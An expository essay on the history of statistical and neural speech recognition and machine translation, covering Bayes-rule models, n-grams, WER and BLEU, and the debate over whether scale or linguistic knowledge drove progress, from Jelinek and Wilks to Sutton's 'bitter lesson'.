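# Scale versus ingenuity in speech recognition and machine translation: how the disputes were settled, and what they say about compute as a predictor

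## How speech recognisers and translation systems are built and scored

In speech recognition, a computer converts recorded speech into written words, and in machine translation it converts text from one human language into another. Both are nearly as old as the digital computer. The mathematician Warren Weaver proposed a statistical approach to translation in 1949. *Automatic Speech Recognition* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a 1952 Bell Labs machine that correctly identified the ten digits, spoken by a single speaker, 97 to 99 percent of the time.

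From the 1970s on, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation disagreed about where further progress would come from. Some wanted to program knowledge of language into the machine, in the form of grammar rules, dictionaries and facts about how people produce speech sounds. Others wanted to estimate probabilities from recordings and text, and expected the estimates to improve with more data and more powerful computers. Statistical systems took over in both fields, and neural networks later replaced them, but people still disagree about why. The answer matters outside the two fields because forecasters and lawmakers now use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a rough sign of what the model can do.

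### Why both tasks are hard

Speech reaches the computer as a continuous wave, mostly without gaps between words, and no two utterances of a word produce the same wave. The difficulty of recognising it depends on the size of the vocabulary, the recording conditions, the speaker's accent, and whether the speaker is talking to a machine or to another person, so an error rate means little unless one knows the test. For systems from 2023 and 2024, Jurafsky and Martin give error rates of 1.4 percent on clearly recorded English audiobooks, 5.8 percent on telephone calls between strangers, 16.2 percent on interviews with speakers of African American English, and 25.5 percent on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. On one Swahili test set the rate was 51.2 percent.

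A translation system starts from clean text, and the difficult part is choosing the output. Ney (2012), in *The Statistical Approach to Speech Recognition and Natural Language Processing*, divides this into choosing the right target words, choosing their positions and making sure the whole sentence is well formed. These decisions affect one another, and words do not always correspond one to one. In an example from Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, the English "nobody" in "John loves nobody" corresponds to two separate parts of the French sentence, "n'" and "personne". Translation is also much harder to score than speech recognition, because a sentence usually has many acceptable translations, whereas a recording has one correct transcript, apart from some differences in spelling conventions.

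### The formula the two fields came to share

IBM started a speech recognition group in 1972. Its longtime head, Frederick Jelinek, had trained in information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels, and so had his colleague Lalit Bahl. They treated speech as such a message. The speaker has a string of words W in mind; the voice, the room and the microphone turn it into an acoustic signal A; the recogniser has to recover W from A. The best guess is the W with the highest probability given the signal, P(W|A). Bayes' theorem rewrites that quantity:

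P(W|A) = P(A|W) × P(W) / P(A)

The signal is the same whichever words one considers, so P(A) cannot change the ranking and drops out. That leaves the formula given by Jelinek, in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, his award lecture of 2009:

Ŵ = the W that maximises P(A|W) × P(W)

The first factor, the acoustic model, measures how likely the sound is if someone speaks these words. The second, the language model, measures how likely anyone is to say them. Suppose a recogniser must choose between "I will be back soonish" and "I will be bassoon dish". If the acoustic model scores the first 0.4 and the second 0.6, but the first is a thousand times more probable in English, the product of the two factors is about 667 times larger for the first.

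In 1987 the IBM group began to work on translation from French and kept the formula, changing only the letters:

Ê = the E that maximises P(F|E) × P(E)

F is the French sentence and E is a candidate English one. The formula is derived by pretending that the French writer thought of an English sentence and garbled it into French. In *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (1993), Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues called the formula the "Fundamental Equation of Machine Translation" and admitted that it was "fanciful at best" as a picture of human translators.

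To translate French into English, a system looks for the English sentence with the highest P(E|F). The translation models were too crude to estimate this directly, because they spread most of their probability over strings of words that are not sentences in any language. A model of P(E|F) with this flaw would produce ungrammatical English. The flaw does no harm in a model of P(F|E), because the French sentence already exists and is well formed. Bayes' rule lets the system combine P(F|E) with a language model, P(E). The translation model then only has to favour English strings that contain the right words in roughly the right places, and the language model handles the grammar.

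Ney explains that the split also has a practical advantage, because each factor can be estimated from different data. Estimating P(F|E) requires parallel text (texts paired with their translations), while P(E) requires only English text, which is far more plentiful. The IBM group had a ready source of parallel text, because Canadian law requires parliament to keep its proceedings in both English and French. Brown and colleagues extracted about three million sentence pairs from these proceedings, but used only 40,000 in their first experiment, to estimate some 81 million parameters.

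Both formulas define the best string but not how to find it. There are far too many candidates to try, so in both fields a search program extends the most promising partial answers and discards the rest. An output can be wrong because of either model or because the search discarded the right answer.

### Hidden Markov models

The IBM group used a hidden Markov model for P(A|W). This is a probabilistic model in which a sequence of unseen states produces the observed signal. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Hidden Markov Models*, explain it with an example by Jason Eisner. A climatologist has no weather records for a past summer, only a diary of how many ice creams someone ate each day. The weather is the hidden state and the number of ice creams is the observation. The model consists of a few tables of probabilities. The first day is hot with probability 0.8. After a hot day, the next day is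 hot with probability 0.6 and cold with probability 0.4; after a cold day, hot and cold are equally likely. On a hot day, the person eats three ice creams with probability 0.4 and one with probability 0.2. On a cold day, those probabilities are 0.1 and 0.5.

Say the diary reads 3, 1, 3. The sequence hot, cold, hot has probability

(0.8 × 0.4) × (0.4 × 0.5) × (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.0128

Three hot days in a row comes to 0.0092, and the other six possibilities are lower, so hot, cold, hot is the best guess. A long recording has too many possible sequences to list. The Viterbi algorithm avoids listing them by working from left to right and keeping only the best route into each state at each step.

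In a speech recogniser, the hidden states are parts of speech sounds, and the observations are measurements of the signal, which IBM took every hundredth of a second. The model assumes that each state depends only on the one before it, and each measurement only on the current state. Real speech does not fit these assumptions, but Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014), in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, defend the model as an approximation rather than a description of language itself. They argue that if some earlier context matters, the designer can add a state for it.

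A procedure called expectation-maximisation estimates the probabilities from data. It starts with a guess at them, uses that guess to compute how probable each way of lining up states and signal is, re-estimates the probabilities with those weights, and repeats. Nobody has to mark where in a recording each sound begins. The IBM group used the same procedure in translation to estimate which English words go with which French ones. It produced sensible pairs, such as "not" with "pas", but it also made "bravo" the most probable French for "hear", because English-speaking members of the Canadian parliament shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking ones shout "Bravo!"

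### N-gram models and smoothing

The language model, P(W), was harder to build than it looked. A linguist on loan to Jelinek's group offered to "just make a little grammar" but never produced one. The group settled for a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. Like other n-gram models, it gets its probabilities from counts of word sequences. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate the counting in *N-gram Language Models* with three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". "I" occurs three times and "am" follows it twice, so the estimated probability of "am" after "I" is 2/3.

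Such models are crude, but they capture a good deal of word order. Brown and colleagues took 38 English sentences of ten words or fewer, scrambled the words of each, and picked the order that a trigram model rated most probable. This restored 24 sentences exactly and another 8 with their meaning intact. The other 6 came out as nonsense, and Brown and colleagues expected much worse results on longer sentences.

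The trouble is zeros. IBM's dictation system Tangora had a vocabulary of 5,000 words, which allows 125 billion different trigrams. No collection of text contains more than a sliver of them, and plenty of the missing ones are good English. A trigram with a count of zero gets a probability of zero, which makes the whole sentence impossible, so that the recogniser is bound to get it wrong whenever someone says it. Smoothing is the general name for ways of giving some probability to what the training text happens to lack. Jelinek's group first used linear interpolation, a weighted average of three estimates:

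P̂(w₃|w₁,w₂) = λ₃ f(w₃|w₁,w₂) + λ₂ f(w₃|w₂) + λ₁ f(w₃)

Here f is a relative frequency in the training text. The three frequencies measure how often w₃ follows the two previous words, how often it follows the previous word alone, and how often it occurs at all. The weights λ are non-negative and add up to 1. Engineers usually set them using separate text from that used for the counts.

Take the phrase "Sam I do", which is absent from the three sentences above. "Sam I" occurs once, and "am" follows it, so the trigram frequency is 0. "Do" follows "I" in one case out of three, and it makes up one of the fourteen words. With illustrative weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the estimate is

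0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 1/14 ≈ 0.107

The phrase is now possible, and more text would sharpen the estimate.

### Word error rate and BLEU

Word error rate compares a system's transcript with a correct one. A program lines up the two so that as few changes as possible turn one into the other, then counts them:

Word error rate = 100 × (substitutions + insertions + deletions) / words in the correct transcript

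Jurafsky and Martin work through an example from a telephone call in which the speaker said "i um the phone is i left the portable phone upstairs last night". The recogniser's output, which included "portable form of stores", had six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion against thirteen spoken words, so the word error rate is 10/13, or 76.9 percent. Because insertions count, the rate can exceed 100 percent. A wrong "a" counts as much as a wrong "Tuesday". Before scoring, testers commonly remove "uh" and "um" and treat "I'm" and "I am" as equal, and two published rates are comparable only if testers applied the same rules to both.

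Translation needs a score that tolerates some variety. BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced in 2002, measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with one or more human reference translations. For sequences of one, two, three and four words it takes the share of the system's sequences that also occur in a reference (p₁ to p₄). A repeated sequence earns credit only as often as a reference contains it. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, times a penalty for output shorter than the reference:

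BLEU = penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

If the output has c words and the reference has r, the penalty is e^(1 − r/c) when c is smaller than r and 1 otherwise.

Suppose the reference is "the committee approved the new budget on Friday" and the system's output is "the committee approved the budget on Friday". All 7 single words in the output match the reference, as do 5 of its 6 pairs of adjacent words, 3 of 5 triples and 1 of 4 quadruples. The product of these four shares is 0.125, and its fourth root is 0.595. Because the output has seven words and the reference has eight, this is multiplied by a brevity penalty of 0.867. The resulting BLEU score is 0.515, which researchers usually write as 51.5.

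The translation "on Friday the panel passed the new budget" is perfectly good, but it scores zero because it shares no run of four words with the reference. Researchers therefore compute BLEU over a whole test set, where such accidents partly average out. BLEU also gives higher scores to familiar wording, which favours some kinds of translation system over others.

BLEU has since lost ground to newer metrics such as *COMET* and *MetricX*, which use neural networks tuned on human ratings to compare texts beyond their surface wording. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) still calls human evaluation the gold standard, but notes that evaluators differ in skill and leniency. WMT (2026), the field's main annual competition, has people judge its entries. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked that year's entries automatically.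 GPT 5.5 and other strong general-purpose systems came near the top, as did human post-editing, but translations that people wrote from scratch came in the middle. Without human judgments, nobody can tell whether this ranking reflects the quality of the translations or a flaw in the metric.

### Scale, hand-built structure and learning method

People debating speech recognition and machine translation tend to contrast scale with ingenuity, but "ingenuity" covers two different things. IBM's recogniser used both kinds of ingenuity, along with scale.

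Scale is the amount of training data and computation used to build or run a system. Running the same trigram-counting program on a billion words of text instead of a million, for example, increases the scale.

Hand-built structure is knowledge of language that people write into a system. An example is the recogniser's pronunciation lexicon, which listed "table" as the sounds T, EI, B, L.

A learning method is the model design and training procedure a system uses to learn from data. One example is interpolated smoothing, which somebody had to invent. It improves predictions using the same text and the same computer, but it contains no facts about English and works just as well on French.

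Huang and colleagues make part of this distinction in their list of what the field did not know how to do in 1976, where statistical modelling and machine learning form one entry, and training data and computing resources another. Some cases are hard to classify. In 1987 IBM commissioned the University of Lancaster to produce a treebank, a collection of sentences with their grammar marked by hand. The markings are human knowledge of grammar, but the system used them as examples to learn from, so it seems fairest to count them as data. Dividing speech into sounds, words and sentences is also an idea from linguistics, even when every number in the model comes from recordings.

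### From the shared formula to language models

Neural networks first replaced only the part of the recogniser that scores how well a sound fits a state. Later systems dropped the two-factor formula and used one network trained to estimate P(W|A), or P(E|F), directly. In OpenAI's recogniser Whisper, for example, an encoder turns the sound into lists of numbers, and a decoder predicts each piece of the transcript from those numbers and the text so far. The decoder therefore also does the job of a language model. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of audio. Because such systems learn nearly everything from data, researchers can fit them with scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's error to its size, its data or its training compute.

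General-purpose language models are now used for translation. Freitag, Gowda and colleagues (2024) ran that year's WMT competition and collected translations from eight large language models to compare with the entries. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) at the University of Amsterdam used language models to write and refine a pool of candidate translations, then to compare the candidates in pairs and vote for the best.

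| Year | Field | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1966 | Translation | ALPAC, a committee advising US government agencies, publishes its report on machine translation |
| 1971–72 | Speech | ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, starts a speech understanding programme; IBM sets up its speech recognition group |
| 1975–76 | Speech | Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University publish the Dragon and Harpy recognisers |
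| 1984 | Speech | IBM's Tangora takes dictation, with pauses between words, from a 5,000-word vocabulary |
| 1987–90 | Translation | IBM begins work on statistical translation and publishes its approach |
| 1994 | Translation | ARPA, today called DARPA, evaluates IBM's system alongside Systran, a rule-based one |
| 2002 | Translation | IBM researchers publish BLEU |
| 2006 | Translation | Google launches Google Translate with a statistical system |
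| 2012 | Speech | Several groups publish recognisers that combine deep neural networks with hidden Markov models |
| 2016–17 | Translation | Google moves Translate to a neural network; Google researchers publish the transformer, the network design behind today's language models |
| 2022 | Speech | OpenAI releases Whisper |
| 2026 | Both | Wu and colleagues enter language models in all 23 translation directions at WMT; language models that accept audio also transcribe speech |

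## The view that data and computing power decided the matter

Many AI researchers think statistical systems beat hand-written rules in speech recognition and machine translation because they could take better advantage of more data and faster computers. The IBM speech group worked from a similar assumption starting in the 1970s. Researchers at Microsoft and Google later argued for this view from their experience with very large collections of text, and in 2019 Richard Sutton extended it to AI in general.

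### Language as a signal to estimate

When IBM set up its speech group in 1972, few people thought that statistics had much to offer the study of language. Mark Liberman's 2010 obituary *Fred Jelinek* traces this view largely to Noam Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures* of 1957. Chomsky compared the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order. Only the original is grammatical, but presumably nobody had ever said either, so he concluded that any statistical model would reject both alike. The conclusion does not follow, because a model with smoothing can give different probabilities to word sequences that its training text lacks. But it was persuasive at the time. Ken Church repeated a remark by one of his professors, "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake," to Liberman in the late 1970s, when Church was a student at MIT.

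IBM had a commercial reason to pursue speech recognition. According to Jelinek, the company worried that computers would soon be fast enough for everything its customers wanted, and somebody suggested that speech recognition would use a lot of computing power. Management lent the new group three linguists, but its leading figures came from other fields. Jelinek came from information theory, and Robert Mercer, who arrived that September, came straight from a physics degree.

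Information theory ignores what a message means, so a fact about language was useful to the group only if it improved the estimate of P(A|W), the acoustic model, or P(W), the language model. In their first experiments, the researchers avoided having to estimate P(W) by using an artificial grammar, which generated sentences such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol." They had written the grammar themselves, so they knew the exact probability of every sentence. Around 1978 they moved on to sentences from IBM's internal correspondence, whose probabilities they had to estimate by counting.

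The group treated sounds in the same way. A speech sound changes with its neighbours, so the researchers wanted a separate model of each sound for each pair of preceding and following sounds. With about 50 sounds, that makes 50³, or 125,000 models, far more than they could estimate from their recordings. They reduced the number by treating some contexts as equivalent, and they chose these with decision trees, a procedure that repeatedly splits the data into groups, rather than by asking a phonetician which neighbours matter. In the terms used here, this is a new learning method. The IBM group relied on many such inventions as well as on counting.

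The group's members did not think that trigrams were a good theory of English either. Liberman recalls in a comment on Language Log's *Obituary for Fred Jelinek at Computational Linguistics* (2010) that Jelinek's favourite adjective for n-gram models was "moronic". Liberman thinks he meant it as a challenge to do better, and the group did try. The researchers hoped that taking account of the parts of speech of the preceding words would improve the language model, but it did not. Language models based on decision trees provide a small example of the case for scale. They did improve on trigrams, but by 2009 Jelinek thought that the gain did not justify the added complication, particularly once the internet had made enormous amounts of text available.

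### "There is no data like more data"

People in the field usually credit this slogan to Mercer, who is said to have used it at a workshop in 1985. A project description from the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science treats it as the IBM group's guiding idea from 1972 on. Read alongside the group's work, it is a point about estimation. Suppose that a phrase occurs on average once in every million words. A sample of a million words has about a 37 percent chance of not containing it at all, and a count of one or two says little about how common it really is. The typical error in such a count, as a share of the count, is roughly

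1/√n

where n is the number of times one would expect to see the phrase. With a million words n is 1, and the error is about 100 percent. With 100 million words n is 100, and the error falls to about 10 percent. Smoothing can supply a sensible guess for a phrase that is missing from the text, but only more text can show how good the guess was. Since most phrases are rare, this affects a large part of what people say.

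The group applied the same reasoning to annotation, preferring quantity to quality. Its members were "sure", as Jelinek puts it with some irony, that grammar would improve on n-grams, and they wanted to learn the grammar statistically from hand-annotated sentences. They wanted as many sentences as possible in the treebank that IBM commissioned from Lancaster in 1987, even if that made the annotation less accurate. They also preferred intelligent native speakers to linguists as annotators, because they thought the native speakers' mistakes would cancel out. Jelinek says that "Lancaster housewives led by a high school drop-out" did the annotation.

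This reasoning holds for random mistakes. If annotators occasionally attach a phrase to the wrong part of a sentence, in no particular pattern, the correct analysis will still be the most common one in a large enough collection. But if they all misunderstand a construction in the same way, a larger collection only reinforces the mistake. Jelinek says the group believed that errors cancel out, but he gives no measurement of this.

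In the 1970s there was very little machine-readable text. Xiaochang Li argues in a history of the period that IBM took up data-intensive methods before the data for them existed, because it needed to create a market for more powerful computers, and that this then helped to drive demand for data. Jacob Green (2026), in *Xiaochang Li, Divination Engines*, a review of the book, contrasts this with the usual story, in which the methods followed the data. If Li is right, abundant data cannot explain why IBM chose statistics, though it may still explain why the choice succeeded. A defender of scale can accept this, since the group was counting on resources that arrived later.

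### The "fire a linguist" remark

The most famous summary of the group's outlook is a joke. Hal Daumé's *Very sad news* (2010) gives it as "Every time I fire a linguist the performance of the recognizer improves" (typo corrected), and notes that Jurafsky and Martin's textbook has a milder version, in which the recognition rate goes up whenever a linguist leaves the group. In another popular account, a linguist resigned, Jelinek hired an engineer instead, and the results improved so much that he encouraged another linguist to go.

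Jelinek made the remark, or something like it, at a 1988 workshop on evaluating language systems. He returned to it in 2004 in "Some of My Best Friends Are Linguists", a talk he gave when accepting a prize for his work on language resources and published as an article the next year. He said he had long hoped that the story was apocryphal, but acknowledged that he had said something of the kind. He denied that his group had been hostile to linguistics, saying that its members had wanted to use linguistic knowledge but had struggled to build it into a statistical system.

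Daumé remembers Jelinek saying, more or less, in his 2009 award lecture that the firings in his joke never happened. In the printed lecture, Jelinek says only that "our" three linguists went back to their original department at IBM around 1978. During the same period, the group hired Jim and Janet Baker, who had built a statistical recogniser at Carnegie Mellon, and switched from an artificial grammar to natural sentences. Even if the group's recogniser had improved just then, nobody could have said which change was responsible. The joke is therefore almost no evidence about the value of linguistics, though it is good evidence of how people saw the group's success at the time.

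### How the doubters came round

Supporters of this view can also cite the people whom the results convinced. When the IBM researchers submitted their first translation results to the Coling conference in 1988, an anonymous reviewer rejected them, commenting that "The crude force of computers is not science." Bob Moore, a specialist in formal grammars, first heard Jelinek speak in 1984. He recalls in *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, a set of tributes collected by Ciprian Chelba (2010), that he was sure the approach "could not possibly be useful". He began to change his mind about five years later, and by 2010 statistical methods dominated his research.

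Conversions like Moore's show that the statistical systems worked, but not why. Moore could have been won over by more data, by better learning methods, or by the meetings DARPA organised, where he says he got to know the approach.

### Rival algorithms on a billion words

In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft Research published an experiment that separated data from method more cleanly. *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* concerns the small task of using context to choose between words that writers confuse, such as "principle" and "principal" or "then" and "than". Its great advantage is that nobody has to label the training examples. Almost any edited text contains the right word in the right place, so a program can hide the word, make a learner guess it and check the answer.

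Researchers had usually trained such systems on a million words or less. Banko and Brill collected a billion words, trained four different learning algorithms on larger and larger portions of them, and tested each on newspaper text. All four kept improving up to the full billion, and each tenfold increase in text raised accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. The differences between the algorithms were small compared with what any of them gained from the extra text, and the weakest algorithm with a billion words beat the strongest with a million. Banko and Brill suggested that the field should reconsider how it divided its money between developing algorithms and collecting text.

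They also let the algorithms vote on each answer, a common way to get slightly more accuracy from several imperfect systems. Voting helped when there was little text, but it helped less as the amount of text grew, and it lowered accuracy with the largest amounts. This is an early example of a clever addition that looked worthwhile only because researchers tested it on small collections.

The experiment compared four learning methods, none of which contained a grammar. It therefore bears on the importance of data relative to the choice of learning method and does not directly test hand-built structure, though it is often cited as a defeat for linguistics. The task also needed no marking by hand. For many other problems in language processing, people must be paid to mark the right answers, and a billion marked words are out of reach. Banko and Brill spent part of the paper on ways to get by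 with less marking. The straight line also means that getting the same improvement again requires ten times as much text.

### The Google argument

Eight years later Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, all of Google, made the broader case in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. Pereira had also been a doubter, and recalls in Chelba's collection that he was not fully convinced when he heard Jelinek argue for data-driven research at a DARPA workshop.

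The title plays on an essay by the physicist Eugene Wigner about how well short mathematical formulas describe nature. Halevy, Norvig and Pereira doubt that such formulas exist for language. Even an enormous grammar of English would be incomplete, so they advise researchers to accept the complexity and represent it with data. Speech recognition and translation had become the great successes of machine learning on language, even though sorting documents by topic looks much easier. They attribute this to the fact that people transcribe and translate every day for their own purposes, while nobody has a similar reason to diagram the grammar of a sentence. Broadcasters caption programmes and parliaments publish their records in two languages, which produces a vast supply of inputs paired with correct outputs.

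"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" also takes up the question of quantity and quality that had occupied the IBM group. In 2006 Google had released counts of word sequences from a trillion words of web text. This text was full of fragments and spelling mistakes, whereas the Brown Corpus, a collection from the 1960s, was carefully balanced and annotated. But the web text was a million times larger, and the article argues that its size outweighed its faults. Google was by then using very large n-gram models in its translation system, and the article describes statistical translation as consisting mostly of huge tables of memorised phrases, where earlier systems had elaborate rules. It concludes that, in general, "simple models and a lot of data trump more elaborate models" with less data.

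That sentence compares a simple model that has much data with an elaborate model that has little, so it leaves open how an elaborate model would do with much data. This gap matters a good deal when explaining what happened in the two fields, though it hardly matters for practical advice, because a team with limited time often does have to choose between improving its model and collecting more text. The article is also a short opinion piece that argues from chosen successes, and a handful of successes can't establish its claim that the rule holds "invariably".

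### Sutton's bitter lesson

So far the argument had been mainly about data. Richard Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, moved computation to the centre. Sutton is a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error, and his essay runs to little more than a page. One can set out its argument like this:

1. The cost of computation falls exponentially. Over slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more of it becomes available.
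2. Building human knowledge into a system helps in the short term. In the long run the gains level off, and the knowledge can hold back further progress because it complicates the system and makes it less able to use extra computation.
3. Two kinds of general method, search (trying out many possibilities) and learning, go on improving as computation grows.
4. Time that researchers spend on one approach is time they do not spend on the other.

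Therefore, general methods that exploit computation outperform others by a large margin in the long run, and researchers should work on those methods and stop building their own knowledge into their systems.

Sutton supports the second and third premises with examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. For speech, he writes that some entrants in a 1970s DARPA competition drew on "knowledge of words, of phonemes, of the human vocal tract", while others used hidden Markov models and did much more computation. The statistical methods won. He sees deep learning as the latest step in this direction, with still less human knowledge, still more computation, and huge training sets. He considers the attempt to make recognisers work the way researchers thought their own minds worked to have been, in the end, "a colossal waste" of their time.

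Sutton gives only four examples, which he chose himself, and he does not look for general methods that used a great deal of computation and failed. But he also offers a reason to expect the pattern. He argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex because the world is, so whatever researchers write down will be a small and oversimplified part of what a system needs. Language illustrates this well. No lexicographer would list "bravo" as the French for "hear", but IBM's program learned the pairing from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament. The example also shows the risk of learning this way, since the translation would be wrong anywhere else.

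Sutton is more careful than his reputation suggests. He says that human knowledge and computation need not conflict, but that they tend to in practice. He also acknowledges that modern vision systems keep a few built-in ideas, including convolution, which amounts to assuming that a pattern useful in one part of an image will be useful in other parts. So he allows a little very general structure, but gives no rule for how much is too much.

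### What the view predicts

The argument yields at least three claims that one can check against the history of the two fields.

On this view, when two systems compete on the same test with enough data and computing power, the one with less hand-written knowledge of language should score better. Checking this requires examining the winning systems' components, because a system that its makers call statistical may still contain a pronunciation dictionary or a hand-written grammar.

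**The winner uses more computation.** This is a separate claim, and testing it requires figures for how many operations each system performed. If a statistical system beat its rivals while performing fewer operations, the result would fit the claim about hand-built structure, but greater computing power could not be the reason it won.

**Built-in knowledge gives gains that later vanish.** The best test is to train the same system with and without some piece of knowledge on increasing amounts of data, and compare the results. If the gap closes or reverses, Sutton is right about that piece of knowledge. If the gap stops narrowing before it closes, or never narrows, he is wrong about it, at least over the range tested. His defenders can still call any surviving gain temporary, because "the long run" has no date. The claim can therefore be tested only if one says in advance how much data or computation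 should be enough to close the gap.

None of this amounts to saying that computing power by itself predicts results. Write S(m, C) for the score that method m reaches with an amount of computation C. Sutton's conclusion is that

S(general method, C) > S(knowledge-based method, C) once C is large enough

This ranks two kinds of method. It does not specify the score that either will reach or how large C must be, and two general methods could still score very differently with the same C. Judging a system from its training compute alone requires the much stronger assumption that S depends mainly on C, whatever the method. Sutton does not make that assumption. By his account, progress in speech recognition took cheap computation, but researchers also had to develop learning methods that used it well.

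## The view that knowledge of language still mattered

By the early 1990s most defenders of linguistic knowledge accepted that statistics could produce a working system. They argued instead that statistical systems would stop improving without help from linguistics, or that they were already getting such help and their builders were slow to admit it. Some of these arguments are about hand-built structure, while others turn out to be about learning methods.

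### Stone soup

Yorick Wilks, a British researcher who had worked on translation through rules and meanings, thought that the quality of the IBM group's translations came from the linguistics it had added to its statistics. He compared the statistics to the stone in a folk tale, in which a traveller offers to make soup from a stone and talks the villagers into adding other ingredients until it tastes good. He made the comparison in *Corpora and Machine Translation* (1993), a conference paper, and again in *Stone Soup and the French Room* (1994).

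According to Wilks, IBM's system had "topped out" at about 40 percent of sentences acceptably translated when it used statistics alone. The group then added tables of word forms, labels for word senses, lists of plurals and an intermediate representation between French and English, and was using or planning to use bilingual dictionaries. He concluded that pure statistics has a limit and that IBM had got past it by adding components that came from other people's work.

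He was a fair-minded opponent. He told his own side not to demand a new kind of evaluation just because IBM was doing well on the existing one. He also told them not to claim that statistics cannot handle metaphor, since many of the sentences IBM's system translated correctly probably contained metaphors. But IBM's early success did not surprise him much, because in his experience a system based on any theory of translation, however bizarre, will translate something.

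Wilks had several reasons to expect a ceiling. English has dependencies that reach beyond three words, and he thought a model of even four-word sequences would take too much computation. IBM's system already needed an hour to translate a ten-word sentence. Statistical programs for searching document collections had stayed below about 80 percent after 35 years, on a task most people considered easier than translation. Finally, a reader can guess about half the words in English text from what came before, and he suspected that statistics could exploit this redundancy and then go no further.

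The redundancy argument is weak because Wilks does not explain how to get from the share of words that a reader can guess to the share of sentences that a program translates well. His point about three-word sequences is much better, but it is an objection only to trigrams, and a statistical model that used more context might not need any grammar.

He also made an economic argument, which does not depend on a ceiling. IBM's method needed an enormous parallel text, and few pairs of languages had one. Those that did were mostly pairs that Systran, the old rule-based system, already translated fairly well. The specialised jobs most in demand, such as airline reservations, had no parallel text comparable to the Canadian parliamentary record. If this is right, rule-based translation should last longest where parallel text is scarce.

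### What IBM added in 1992

IBM had described its additions openly the year before Wilks's first paper. Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992), in *Analysis, Statistical Transfer, and Synthesis in Machine Translation*, explained how the new system rewrote French and English sentences to make them more alike before the statistical model saw them:

- "Has the grocery store any eggs?" became "The grocery store has any eggs", with a marker to show that it was a question.
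- "Je ne sais pas" became "Je sais ne_pas", which turned the two halves of the French negative into one word.
- French adjectives moved in front of their nouns, where English has them.
- Verbs split into an infinitive and a marker for tense. The older system had treated "parle" and "parlé" as unrelated words, and in 30 million words of French only 24 of the 35 forms of "parler" turned up at all.

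Many of the rules worked poorly. The one for English questions succeeded only about 40 percent of the time. The group took what it called "a purely pragmatic attitude" to such failures, judging a transformation by whether it improved the system's performance.

The researchers measured the overall effect by training a simple and an enhanced system on the same 1,778,620 sentence pairs and testing both on the same 100 parliamentary sentences of at most ten words. They judged 39 of the simple system's translations acceptable and 60 of the enhanced system's. The gap of 21 is about three times what chance would typically produce with 100 sentences, so luck is unlikely to explain it, although the researchers were judging their own systems.

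This supports Wilks on one point, since the additions clearly helped. The 39 is probably the source of his 40 percent figure. But one score, from one amount of training text, cannot show that the simple system had a ceiling. That would require training the system on increasing amounts of text and finding that it stopped improving, and Brown and colleagues report no such test.

The 21 extra sentences came from a mix of hand-built and learned structure. People wrote the rules for questions and negatives, and they went through the 40,000 most frequent English words to decide which ones have a fixed pattern of capital letters. But the part-of-speech labels came from a hidden Markov model trained on labelled text, and a statistical procedure discovered the word senses, such as "prendre" with a car as opposed to "prendre" with a decision. Nobody knows how much each step contributed, because the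 group never applied its pragmatic test to the steps one by one. That would have meant retraining the translation model for every combination of steps, which the group considered too demanding.

Brown and colleagues also offered an explanation of why the rules helped. A theorem of information theory implies that rewriting a sentence cannot add information to it, but rewriting can move information to where a limited model can use it. For example, if an adverb stands between a subject and its verb, moving the adverb out of the way lets a trigram model connect the two.

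In IBM's explanation, the rules made up for a weakness in the learning method, so a model that could process a whole sentence would need them less. Wilks's view implies that statistical systems will keep needing linguistic knowledge even as they improve.

### Borrowing in both directions

In 1996 Knoblock collected short statements by Wilks and three other researchers in *Statistical versus knowledge-based machine translation*. In his statement, "Statistical MT ≠ stone soup", Ken Church, then at AT&T, found the debate "somewhat tiresome" and thought that neither approach had made much progress.

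Eduard Hovy of the University of Southern California pointed out that the borrowing had gone both ways. He had worked on Pangloss, a translation system that started with no statistics. A system needs at least 120,000 words to cover a language such as English reasonably well, and he estimated that a person can write no more than a handful of detailed dictionary entries in an hour. At five an hour, 120,000 entries would take one person 24,000 hours, or about twelve years of full-time work, not counting the grammar. Under pressure to cover ordinary newspaper text, the Pangloss team began to collect words and grammar patterns automatically.

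If IBM's borrowing is evidence that statistics alone was not good enough in the early 1990s, Pangloss is equally good evidence against hand-written knowledge alone. Hovy expected every serious future translation system to be a hybrid, and Wilks agreed that neither side could do without the other.

Wilks also argued that IBM got off to a quick start because its language model produced readable English, and a good deal of accuracy came with it. In evaluations, translations that read well also tended to be accurate. His explanation is doubtful, because good translators produce text that is both readable and accurate, which is enough to create the correlation. Polishing the English of a bad translation does not correct its mistakes.

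### What speech scientists knew

Around 1991, Victor Zue of MIT argued that speech recognition engineers were ignoring a large body of knowledge about speech. In *From Signals to Symbols to Meaning*, he explains that the "t" in "two" sounds different from the "t" in "ten" because the speaker is already rounding the lips for the next vowel. Phoneticians understood many such effects, but recognisers made little use of them, which Zue attributed mainly to the lack of a "unifying computational framework".

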